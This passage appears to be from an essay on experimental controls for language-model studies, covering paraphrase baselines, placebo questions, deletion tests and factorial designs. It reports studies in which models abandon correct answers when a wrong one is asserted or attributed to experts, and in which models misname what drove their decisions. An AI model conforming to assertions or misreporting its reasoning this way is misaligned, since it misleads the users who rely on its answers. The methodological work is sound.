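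The rise varied greatly with education. Among people with no more than primary education, the average count rose from 1.49 to 2.08, though this rests on only 146 people. Among those with a college education, it was 1.74 in both groups. Ostwald and Riambau suspect that people who find the task hard satisfice by picking a number near the middle, which is higher for a longer list. A test on educated volunteers would therefore have missed this problem. Similarly, a length effect absent in one language model may be present in another.

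Their remedy is to give the control group a false statement as well, so that both lists have five items. They also recommend making the statement improbable rather than absurd. A claim to have spent New Year's Eve at the top of the Eiffel Tower would work, but a claim to be able to teleport might stop people from taking the other items seriously.

Strange filler can also hurt a language model's performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small models from the Llama and Mistral families did worse when researchers padded the input with whitespace, and the paper attributes the loss to length alone. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation. It tested a small Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary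 neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. The two fillers were equally long, so most of the damage must have come from the whitespace. Whitespace did not cause such damage at 2,048 tokens.

Hiding the filler from the model is no better. In a test of finding information in 32,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 96% to 99% with the neutral filler visible. It fell to between 48% and 54% when the experimenters masked the filler but left gaps where it had been, which rarely occur in training.

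Both papers deal with thousands of tokens, while a sentence about an audit adds perhaps fifteen, so length alone is unlikely to matter much. The placebo should still match the audit sentence's length, since this takes no extra effort, but the kind of text deserves more attention than the exact word count.

### Four baselines for a language model

Researchers who study language models use several baselines, which remove different rivals to the explanation they want to test.

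| Baseline | What the comparison removes | What can still be mistaken for the specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, sampled again | The random draw of tokens | Any reaction to an edited prompt |
| Neutral filler of equal length | Also added length and the new position of the question | A reaction to being told something extra |
| An irrelevant sentence | Also the presence of another statement | A reaction to rewording the original text |
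| A paraphrase that changes as many tokens as the treatment | Sampling noise and the reaction to rewording | A reaction to added length or to the particular words |

Experimenters should at least sample the same prompt again to see how much the output varies by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a GPT model its own output for 30 steps and sorted the final texts into groups. When a passage of up to 400 tokens was inserted during a run, the run ended in a different group from its matched undisturbed run in about 67% of cases. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so the insertion added about 32 percentage points. In a short task at temperature 0, repeated runs usually give the same answer, so this baseline excludes almost nothing, and even a change caused by a comma will appear to exceed chance variation.

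When the treatment is an instruction, another instruction makes a better placebo than filler. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing connections that the data do not support. The placebo, a reminder of about the same length, mostly asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. Both reminders altered features (patterns of activity inside the model) related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially strengthened features related to analytical and causal reasoning. The placebo also asked the model to consider both groups in the data, which may be part of what the real reminder achieves. If so, the difference between the two underestimates the real reminder's effect.

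The paraphrase baseline is the change in answers produced by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. It suits treatments that replace words instead of adding them. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared three ways of reframing a decision with paraphrases that kept the original framing, using the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the model's chosen answer changes. The flip rate was 21.3 percentage points higher than the paraphrase baseline for value-tinted narration and 8.6 points higher for temporal slice. The third reframing, a more vivid narration, changed answers no more often than a paraphrase did, but without the baseline its flip rate would have looked like an effect.

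For a fair comparison, the placebo edit should also be similar in size to the treatment edit. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) changed morally irrelevant details in a scenario about insider trading and measured how strongly each change was associated with four models' verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the name of the manager, the AI system, the tools or the traded stock gave values of 0.11 to 0.16. Changing the layout or the company name, which appears in many places, gave 0.20 to 0.25. Rewriting the sentences gave more than 0.53. Almost no one-word treatment will therefore appear effective when the placebo is a full rewrite, and if the placebo only changes the stock symbol, almost any full rewrite will appear effective.

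### A gender swap and a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Compared to What?*. Researchers often look for bias by changing one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and counting how many answers change. Yang and colleagues argue that each edit is a compound treatment, one that changes several things at once. Replacing "male" with "female" changes both the attribute and the prompt's tokens, and a model may react to either.

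One study used 919 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, leaving out any for which gender is clinically relevant. Swapping all the gendered words changed 14.9% of the answers from a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence instead, with the gender left alone and about as many tokens changed, altered 14.1%. The 0.8-point difference was well within chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9% would have looked like a serious bias.

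For each question, the test needs the original prompt pᵢ, the treated prompt pᵢ′ and the paraphrase pᵢ″. The experimenter measures how far the model's answer moves from the original under each edit, and subtracts:

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

If the average of Δᵢ exceeds zero by more than chance allows, the treatment moves answers further than a paraphrase does. Comparing the two edits on the same question removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions. A paired t-test is enough when d is a number for each question. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues resampled the questions at least 1,000 times and counted how often the difference disappeared.

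The distance d can be the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02. The flip rate would not count this change, because "yes" remains the more probable answer.

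Yang and colleagues used the test to recheck a published study in which changes to patients' gender and writing style appeared to influence models' medical advice. They reused its 100 patient descriptions and its questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, or needed resources such as lab tests. Four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. With that correction, about one test in 240 would be significant by chance, so five is more than chance would usually produce. But the five are not independent findings, because they all involve the smaller model and the same edit, which used expressive language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

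The choice of baseline made a large difference. For the question about managing at home, the table shows how far each edit's flip rate exceeded each of two baseline rates, in percentage points. The irrelevant sentence was "A family member came with me to the appointment."

| Edit | 8B model, over sentence | 8B model, over paraphrase | 70B model, over sentence | 70B model, over paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
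| Gender swapped | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hesitant language | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Expressive language | 26 | 17 | 10 | 2 |

The sizeable effects that hesitant and expressive language seem to have, compared with the irrelevant sentence, could come mostly from the amount of rewriting. These edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the description contained, while the sentence added only a handful. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions to different degrees, the flip rate on the home question rose from 6% with 5% of tokens changed to 14% with 60% changed. The sentence is also not quite irrelevant, since a patient who has been to an appointment has already decided to see a doctor.

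Matching the amount of rewriting was hard for the larger edits. A second model, GPT-5.2, wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts at each. It came within half a percentage point of the target for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens. Every paraphrase that missed its target changed too little, which gave the treatment an advantage. Half of the paraphrases for expressive language reached at least 97% of their target, so this advantage probably does not account for the whole 17-point excess.

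Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to every version of every prompt to test whether each edit changed the answers by more than random token sampling would. It did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. An experimenter who had controlled only for sampling noise would have reported all 14. However, the two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is also more demanding for other reasons, so general prompt sensitivity may not explain all 12 failures to exceed the baseline.

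A test that dismisses nearly every apparent effect might be insensitive, so the paper includes a positive control. Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, 84 and 96 points above the paraphrase baseline. For a negative control, they kept the question and made the patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of five measures showed no effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is unremarkable when five measures are tested at the 5% level.

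The positive control shows that the procedure can detect an enormous effect, but not that it can detect a modest one. The procedure's sensitivity was low for the 100 patient descriptions. If two edits each flip 10% of the answers independently, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, and the excess must be about 11 points to reach the corrected threshold. The flip rate would usually have failed to reveal the effect of a gender swap that truly changed the advice for one patient in twenty.

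### Direction as well as size

Flip rate and JSD are unsigned measures, which capture how much an answer changes but not in which direction, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 counts the same as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. Random changes therefore add up, and a model whose answers change erratically will score high after any edit. With a signed measure, such as the average change in log-odds, random changes in opposite directions cancel.

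Suppose an experimenter asks a model 800 questions to find out whether the audit sentence makes it answer "unsure" more often. Before any edit, the log-odds of "unsure" are spread evenly from −4 to +4, with 100 questions in each one-unit interval. The model answers "unsure" whenever the log-odds are above zero. Any edit raises the log-odds by 1 for a random half of the questions and lowers them by 1 for the other half. The audit sentence also has a real effect of +0.3 on all 800 questions.

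| | Paraphrase | Audit sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shift for half of the questions | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Shift for the other half | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Answers that change to "unsure" | 50 | 65 |
| Answers that change from "unsure" | 50 | 35 |
| Flip rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average shift in log-odds | 0 | +0.3 |

An upward push of 1.3 changes the answers to questions that started between −1.3 and 0. There are 130 of these, and half get the upward push, so 65 answers flip. The other entries are calculated the same way. The audit sentence's real effect adds 15 flips in one direction and removes 15 in the other, so the flip rate is the same as for the paraphrase and doesn't reveal the effect.

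The average shift shows the effect clearly. The paired difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of about 1.4 across questions, so the standard error of its mean is 1.4/√800, or about 0.05. The shift of 0.3 is six times that. The flips also show the effect if the experimenter records their direction, since "unsure" gains 30 answers, or 3.75 percentage points, after the audit sentence and none after the paraphrase. But counting flips is a cruder measure, and this gain is only about two standard errors.

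JSD does slightly better than the flip rate. It grows roughly with the square of a shift, and the average squared shift is 1² for the paraphrase and 1² + 0.3² for the audit sentence, or 9% more. If the random shifts varied in size, as real ones do, rather than always being 1, this 9% excess would be only about one standard error, and the experimenter would probably miss it too.

Yang and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They asked two Qwen models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Half of the swaps turned a man into a woman and half did the reverse. With d = +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, they fitted

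Δᵢ = βdᵢ + error

where Δᵢ is now the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and a paraphrase of the original. The estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ. If paraphrasing made "professor" more likely for everyone, that shift would enter with a plus sign half the time and a minus sign the other half, so it would cancel along with the random changes.

For the larger model, β was −0.485, which means that making a person female cut the odds of "professor" by about 38%, an effect far beyond chance. The swap's flip rate exceeded the paraphrase's by only 0.7 percentage points, because the models were nearly certain about most biographies. At even odds, a shift of −0.485 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. At log-odds of 5, it lowers the probability from 99.3% to 98.9%, and the answer stays the same. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip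 rate no longer showed a significant effect in the smaller model (p = 0.09), while the signed estimate was still clear at −0.551. JSD also detected the bias in both sets, so an unsigned measure based on probabilities can work when there are thousands of items, although it doesn't show whom the bias favours.

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues reran DiscrimEval, in which a model makes yes/no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders in 70 scenarios. In the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the size of the effect in the biographies. None of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues concluded that the demographic signal is indistinguishable from the reaction to a paraphrase, but all five measures in that test were unsigned, so whether a signed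 test would detect a demographic effect remains open.

An average shift of 1.00 could still be a real directional effect on top of large random ones. Comparing it with the average signed shift after the paraphrases would test this. If the paraphrase shifts averaged zero and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would be 3/√70, or 0.36, and the effect of race would be clear. If the paraphrases had also raised the log-odds by 1.00, there would be no shift left to attribute to race. Yang and colleagues skipped their regression here because each comparison runs in only one direction, from a single reference profile, but the two averages can still be compared.

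Signed measures can miss effects that go in opposite directions. A gender swap might make a model suspect heart disease more often in some patients and less often in others, and the average could be zero even though gender mattered every time. An experimenter who expects effects in both directions needs an unsigned measure, or a signed prediction for each group of questions. Signed measures also still need a placebo, because averaging doesn't cancel a shift that is always in the same direction. The redundant sentences in Cannell's health survey, for example, led people to report more problems.

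### When a treatment fails to beat the paraphrase

A paraphrase baseline assumes that the paraphrase keeps the meaning, but the paraphrases researchers use do not always do so. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the MMLU exam in two ways and tested 23 models on both versions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while rearranging sentences without changing the words lowered it by 1.64. In one rewritten question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motives, the correct answer had changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions said to preserve technical terms. A student who knew the theory by name might fail that question too. Part of the 7.72-point drop therefore reflects lost information rather than sensitivity to wording.

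Milder cases are harder to spot. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the paraphrase used as a baseline for a one-word gender swap changed a patient's "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache". Many readers would take "fairly intense" as a little worse, which could affect the model's answer about whether the patient should see a doctor. A longer paraphrase of the same message added that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab, which the patient had never said.

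The strength of a model's reaction to a paraphrase doesn't show whether the paraphrase kept the original meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites meant to preserve meaning sometimes shifted a measure of a model's internal processing more than edits meant to change it. Someone has to read the paraphrases, preferably before seeing any results, and discard those that add or lose something relevant. It also helps to match the kind of paraphrase to the kind of treatment. If the treatment swaps single words, the paraphrases should also change single words, because a baseline of rearranged sentences would be too easy to exceed.

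Paraphrases that alter the meaning inflate the baseline, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes the test conservative. A treatment that doesn't beat such a baseline may still have an effect, masked by the unintended effects of the paraphrases. The test is therefore a sensible choice for someone who wants to claim that a framing matters, but it is too lenient for someone who wants to show that a model is free of bias, because careless paraphrasing makes bias harder to detect.

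Even with perfect paraphrases, a nonsignificant difference from the baseline does not show that the specific effect is zero. In the exam questions, the gender swap changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4. The data are compatible with no excess and with an excess of 3 answers in 100, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. To support a claim that the effect is negligible, researchers would have to set a threshold for "negligible" beforehand and show that the whole interval lies below it.

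The excess in flips also doesn't measure the share of answers that gender influences. In the audit example, a real effect on all 800 questions produced no excess. The 14.1% and the 14.9% may concern partly different questions, and gender may have changed some answers while others that would have flipped anyway stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models on the exam questions. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, changed 6.0% of its answers after a paraphrase and 7.4% after the gender swap. The excess of 1.4 points was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and so was the excess in JSD. The smaller model's raw flip rate after the gender swap was twice as high, but only the larger model showed evidence of reacting to gender in particular when compared with the paraphrase baseline, possibly because its answers were steadier and a small effect was easier to see.

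## Finding which part of a manipulation does the work

Placebo sentences and paraphrases can show that the audit sentence has more effect than an arbitrary edit, but not why. The model may admit uncertainty more often because someone will check its answers, because an audit suggests that the questions are hard, or because the sentence makes the user sound like a professional. To find out, researchers can ask what else readers infer from the text, or test its parts separately.

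### What one word implies

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked readers what they inferred. They showed 3,080 Americans a scenario in which a country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. They then said whether the United States should attack the country's nuclear sites.

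They also guessed at ten other features of the country that the basic version of the text did not mention. People who read that it was a democracy thought it richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and white, and more likely to be an ally and trading partner of the United States. All ten guesses differed significantly between the two groups. If fewer people want to attack the democracy, that may be because they think it is an ally.

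Two versions of a text have information equivalence if they give readers different beliefs about the intended feature but not about anything else that matters to the answer. Random assignment does not guarantee this. If the text describes a country, for example, each group of readers still imagines a different one.

Whether this is a problem depends on the question. An earlier draft of the article, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), distinguishes the effect of being a democracy from the effect of being described as one. The second effect includes whatever readers infer from the description. Likewise, a developer deciding whether to add the audit sentence to a prompt needs only its total effect, but concluding that accountability makes models more candid requires information equivalence.

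### From text to belief to answer

Dafoe and colleagues draw the problem as a diagram in which arrows show causes. The text (Z) affects the belief that the country is a democracy (D), which affects the answer about an attack (Y). Background beliefs (B), for instance about alliances, also affect the answer. A person's worldview and personality influence D, B and Y, so comparing people who happen to believe different things about the country would be misleading. The random text avoids this by acting as an instrumental variable, something random that changes a cause of interest so that researchers can trace its effects.

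The inference works only if the text affects the answer through D alone, a condition called the exclusion restriction. An arrow from the text to B breaks it. The text must also change D for at least some people, and must not push anyone's belief the wrong way. Under these conditions, the size of the effect among people whose belief the text changed is

effect of the belief = (difference in Y between versions) / (difference in D between versions)

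Suppose the word "democracy" lowers support for an attack by 12 percentage points and raises the share of people who believe the country is a democracy by 40 points. If the word affects support only through that belief, the effect of the belief is 12/0.40, or 30 points. But if the word also raises the share who think the country is an ally by 20 points, and thinking so lowers support by 30 points, then 6 of the 12 points come from the supposed alliance. The true effect of believing the country is a democracy is then 6/0.40, or 15 points. The first estimate is 15 points too large because dividing by 0.40 also scales up the 6 points that came from the supposed alliance.

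Weak manipulations of this kind are common. In the 2015 draft, readers of the basic text rated the "democracy" only 3.3 on a scale from −10 to 10, where full democracies score 10. They had apparently reinterpreted the word to fit a threatening country with a nuclear programme.

### Placebo questions and three remedies

A placebo question asks about a feature that the manipulation should not change. Dafoe and colleagues look for features that readers might infer from the text, that could affect the main answer, and that the factor of interest does not cause. Wealth may fail the last condition, because democracy might make a country richer, so they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier.

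They predict which beliefs will change by assuming that readers infer whatever usually accompanies democracy in the real world. The results fit this assumption well. Military spending differs little between real democracies and other countries, and it was also the feature on which the two groups of readers differed least in their beliefs.

They tested three ways to prevent such inferences. The simplest, a statement that the scenario was general and not about a specific country in the news, made no visible difference.

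The second was to specify details, in this case the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, such as joint military exercises, but not about region, wealth, religion, race or oil. Adding more details does not fully solve the problem, because a long list soon describes a country that could not exist. A detail can even make the problem worse. For example, setting the scenario in the Middle East would make "democracy" more informative about religion. According to the draft, the correlation between being a democracy and being an Islamic country is −0.67 there, compared with −0.47 worldwide.

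The third remedy was an embedded natural experiment, a story in which the feature arises by chance. Country A was a fragile democracy whose army would probably seize power if its popular president died. An officer shot the president. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the bullet hit the president's shoulder and the democracy survived. The path of a bullet is unrelated to a country's religion or trade, so readers have little reason to infer anything about them from the outcome. The differences in background beliefs were much smaller for most features, and smaller even for alliances and trade, which the detailed version had specified.

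The 2015 draft says that credible natural experiments "eliminate confounding on all factors", although its results still showed significant differences for region, religion and race. The 2018 article says only that they can reduce such differences, and that they raise other problems. For example, a president who survives an assassination attempt may attract sympathy unrelated to democracy. The researchers therefore tested a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. It gave a similar estimate, so sympathy is unlikely to explain the result. However, both stories concern fragile regimes, and the effect could differ for a country like Belgium.

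Even a lottery did not fully prevent people from drawing unintended inferences. In another experiment, people who imagined working for a company that subsidised childcare inferred that it was family-friendly in other ways too. In the natural-experiment version, the company gave out childcare places by lottery, and participants imagined that they had either won or lost. Winning a lottery is no evidence about the company's other policies, yet winners and losers still had somewhat different beliefs about the company.

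The 2018 article suggests that this happened because the text did not give the odds. Suppose readers think it equally likely that the company has places for 10% or for 50% of applicants. By Bayes' rule, a winner should then believe that the chance it has places for 50% is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, while a loser should believe it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Stating the odds would remove this difference. The lottery version also told everyone that a magazine had named the company one of the best employers, so the lottery may not be the only reason the differences were smaller.

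In the nuclear scenario, the main conclusion held. People were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the text, and the effect was slightly larger in the natural experiment. Differences on placebo questions are a reason to doubt an inference, but they don't prove it wrong.

### Putting placebo questions to a model

Language models fill in missing details too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, priced from zero to twice the normal amount. In separate requests, they asked the model to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained until the product expired. All three numbers rose with the current price. A customer who sees a price of $8 and remembers paying about that much last time has not experienced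 a price increase.

This affected the main results. When about 1,000 Americans answered similar questions, fewer wanted to buy a product as its price rose. In the model's answers, willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell.

An experimenter can test the audit sentence the same way:

1. Write placebo questions about things that were settled before anyone decided on an audit, such as how difficult the question is and how much the user knows about the subject.
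2. Send the original prompt with and without the audit sentence, but ask for the answer to one placebo question instead of the usual answer.
3. Start a new conversation for each placebo question.
4. Repeat the procedure with the placebo sentence about a translator.

Suppose the rated difficulty rises from 5.1 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale with the audit sentence and stays at 5.1 with the translator sentence. The audit sentence then makes the model treat the question as harder, which could be enough to make it answer "unsure" more often. A question about how serious a mistake would be is a poor placebo question, because audits do make mistakes more serious. A change in that rating may be part of how the audit sentence affects the model's answers.

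In a survey, a placebo question may make people think about something they would otherwise have ignored, so the 2015 draft recommends asking it after the main question. With a language model, asking the two questions in separate conversations removes this problem. But the model will name a past price whenever it is asked for one, even if no past price affected its decision to buy. A difference in answers to a placebo question therefore shows what the model would infer if asked.

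The absence of a difference can also mislead. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to play a user who either liked or disliked risk, then asked whether the user would choose a vivid orange phone case or a muted grey one. Some prompts added that the user had no preference about colour. In five open models, changing the attitude to risk still shifted such unrelated choices by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, choices shifted that much in at most 3.6% of scenarios.

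In a simulated investment decision, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of the attitude to risk by 25.5 points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no preference. A placebo question about preferences would have missed this effect, so placebo questions that ask for a choice instead of a description are worth adding. In the audit experiment, for example, the model could choose between two equally good layouts for its answer. If the audit sentence shifts that choice, it affects more than how the model handles uncertainty.

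Specifying the missing details has the same drawback for models as for people, and Gui and Toubia found another. Whatever the prompt mentions, such as a competitor's price that real shoppers often ignore, has too much influence on a simulated customer. They recommend revealing the experimental design to the model instead, which improved the results for every model they tested. Like the lottery, this gives the model a reason not to infer anything from the price. It also tells the model that it is in an experiment, which may create a demand effect, so the experimenter should also vary the stated expectation.

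In an embedded natural experiment for the audit, researchers could tell the model that a coin toss decides which conversations an auditor will read, and whether it selected this one. The prompts in both arms then mention an audit, have nearly the same length and give the same odds. But the baseline is now a model that has been told no auditor will read its answer, and it might be less careful than a model that has read nothing about audits.

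### Removing the speaker

Deleting part of a prompt is a better test of its influence than asking the model which part mattered. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that a model named as decisive with the one that a statistical analysis of its choices identified. In the 314 test cases where the two differed, deleting the attribute the model named changed its choice 36.0% of the time, while deleting the one identified by the analysis changed it 59.2% of the time. Any deletion also edits the prompt, however, so part of both figures may be general prompt sensitivity.

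*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) uses deletion to study conformity. Earlier experiments had found that models give up correct answers when other people or models endorse a wrong one, and researchers usually attributed this to social pressure. But a line such as "Person 1: The answer is B" contains both a speaker and an answer, and the answer alone might be enough to make the model switch.

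In their experiment, a model first answered a multiple-choice question. The experimenters then inserted some text and asked again. In the main conditions, the text was six lines that all named the wrong option the model had considered most likely. The table shows how often six models, tested on seven datasets, abandoned a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
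| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people who say they are fairly sure | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Comparing the expert panel with the request to double-check would suggest that conformity accounts for 69 percentage points. Of these, 9 come from adding six lines of any kind, 47 from naming the wrong answer and 13 from attributing it to experts. This split depends on which conditions are compared. Attributing the answer to numbered persons lowered the rate by 9 points relative to naming no speaker, so the effect of attributing it to experts is 22 points when measured against numbered persons.

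The averages also hide differences between models. Adding numbered persons lowered the rate from 91.8% to 60.9% in the largest Qwen model but raised it from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama. The expert panel always raised the rate, by 1.6 to 29.7 points.

The lines with the nonexistent option serve as a placebo. They show that six assertions do not by themselves disrupt the model's answers, but not that the model ignored them. Hu and Qu read only the probabilities of the available options, so they could not have detected a preference for "E" on a question with four options.

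In a closer comparison, the six lines without a speaker named the correct option, and models still abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers. That is more than after the neutral reminders, so the reminders may understate how much repeated assertions disturb a model. Changing only the letter in the six lines, from the right answer to the wrong one, raised the rate by 41 percentage points.

Repetition seems to matter less than the assertion itself. In a test with two of the models, a single line without a speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 74.7%. The rate was 51.3% with one named speaker and 62.7% with six.

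Hu and Qu also used minimal pairs, keeping the six lines identical and changing only a short clause that named their source. With the same two models, the share of answers overturned was 97.0% without a source, 91.5% for a person, 85.3% for a database, 98.7% for an expert and 98.9% for a retrieved reference. It fell to 52.0% when the clause called the text an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu conclude that models respond to whether a text looks like evidence, not to whether a person seems to be speaking. But because the lines overturned 97% of answers even without a source, these pairs could hardly show that naming one makes the lines more persuasive.

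The expert panel itself combined two treatments, an introduction about "expert professors" followed by lines labelled "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on. On questions where the model had been less than 90% confident, the labels alone added 1.9 points and the introduction another 8.8. The introduction combines academic status with the idea of a panel, so one could divide it further.

Removing the speaker does not remove every social cue, since a model may take the lines as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt. Hu and Qu tested this by presenting the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log, which still overturned 67.7% of correct answers. They also hid the answer options and had the models reply in their own words. The rate without a speaker was then 75.4%, but a plain request to double-check overturned about 49% on its own, a difference of only 26.5 points. In this version, the expert panel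 added just 2.1 points.

All six models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Larger models might be less affected by a bare assertion, although the rate rose with size among the three Qwen models.

### Ingredients that overlap

Removing one ingredient shows what it adds to the rest of the text, but these contributions need not add up to the total effect. For example, in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four stronger models a task they could not complete, because a program rejected every submission with a new complaint. At each step, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

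The models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state but actually did nothing. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain", and its response stated that the system had returned to baseline. Szeider replaced the description and the response separately with more neutral versions, and also ran a control with a tool that only reported the system's status. The table shows the change in rating from the step in which a model used the tool to the next step.

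| Model | Both relief texts | Description only | Response only | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

For Gemini, either the description or the response alone lowered the rating as much as both together. An experimenter who removed only one of them would see no change in the rating and wrongly conclude that the removed text had no effect.

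Szeider names the description as the main cause. That fits the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok, but the neutral versions were not entirely neutral. The replacement description still included the phrase "a fresh start", and the replacement response still included a statement that the processing state had been reset. The two texts may overlap because both replacements kept the idea of a reset. Testing this would require a version of the reset tool with no promised effect in its description or response. The status tool can't be used for this test because its name and purpose differ as well as its tone.

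The models also chose when to use a tool. If they did so when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would tend to be lower anyway. Average ratings over the whole session avoid this problem, and Claude's were 3.01 with the relief tool and 3.65 with the status tool. In another condition, Szeider told the models to treat the tools' language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the relief tool, but Claude stopped using it, so there was no before-and-after change to measure for Claude.

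### When to test every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of ingredients. Suppose the audit sentence says both that someone will check the answers and that mistakes will be costly. Crossing the two gives four prompts, with these shares of answers in which the model admits uncertainty:

| | Cost not mentioned | Mistakes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 40% | 48% |
| Someone will check | 50% | 52% |

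The full sentence raises the share by 12 points. Added to the bare prompt one at a time, the check is worth 10 points and the cost 8, which makes 18. Removed from the full sentence one at a time, they are worth 4 and 2, which makes 6. Averaging the two figures for each ingredient gives 7 and 5, which add up to 12. The interaction measures how far the ingredients depart from simple addition:

interaction = both − check only − cost only + neither = 52 − 50 − 48 + 40 = −6 points

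A negative interaction means the ingredients overlap, as they did for Gemini. Ingredients can also depend on each other. If either one alone raised the share only to 41%, the effects of adding each one separately would sum to 2 points, and the effects of removing each one separately would sum to 22.

An experimenter does not always need a full factorial design, which tests every combination of ingredients. Removing only the speaker is enough to find out whether conformity requires one. The full design is needed to divide an effect among several ingredients, or to claim that one of them works regardless of the others. It is also the safest choice when two ingredients convey similar information, because removing only one of them may change nothing.

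Testing every combination of ingredients requires many prompts and answers. Five ingredients that are each present or absent give 32 prompts, and an interaction takes more answers to measure as precisely as an average effect. With 1,000 answers to each of the four prompts above, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the average effect of the check and 3.2 for the interaction, so even an interaction of −6 points would be slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

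Surveys often test only a sample of the possible combinations, because respondents get tired. Weeber and colleagues used models, so they could test every combination of traits in their descriptions of invented people. Some experiments don't cross even two factors. Lin describes a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so any difference could come from the culture or from the language. Running both nationalities in both languages would have separated the two effects.

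Varying the parts of a manipulation independently separates the effects of its words, but a single word can still change several beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues repeated part of a study in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The original study had also varied an assessment of each applicant's work, to distinguish racial hostility from assumptions about work ethic. When the assessment was included, the names no longer led to different beliefs about past employment or criminal convictions, but they still led to different beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. Similarly, swapping a name in every combination of the other details would precisely measure the name's effect on a language model without showing which of the name's associations was responsible.

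## Why one wording per condition is not enough

Replacing the name Emily with Latoya measures the difference between those two names, and another pair might give a different result. Likewise, a sentence about an audit is only one of many ways to tell a language model that someone will check its answers.

### One witness per age group

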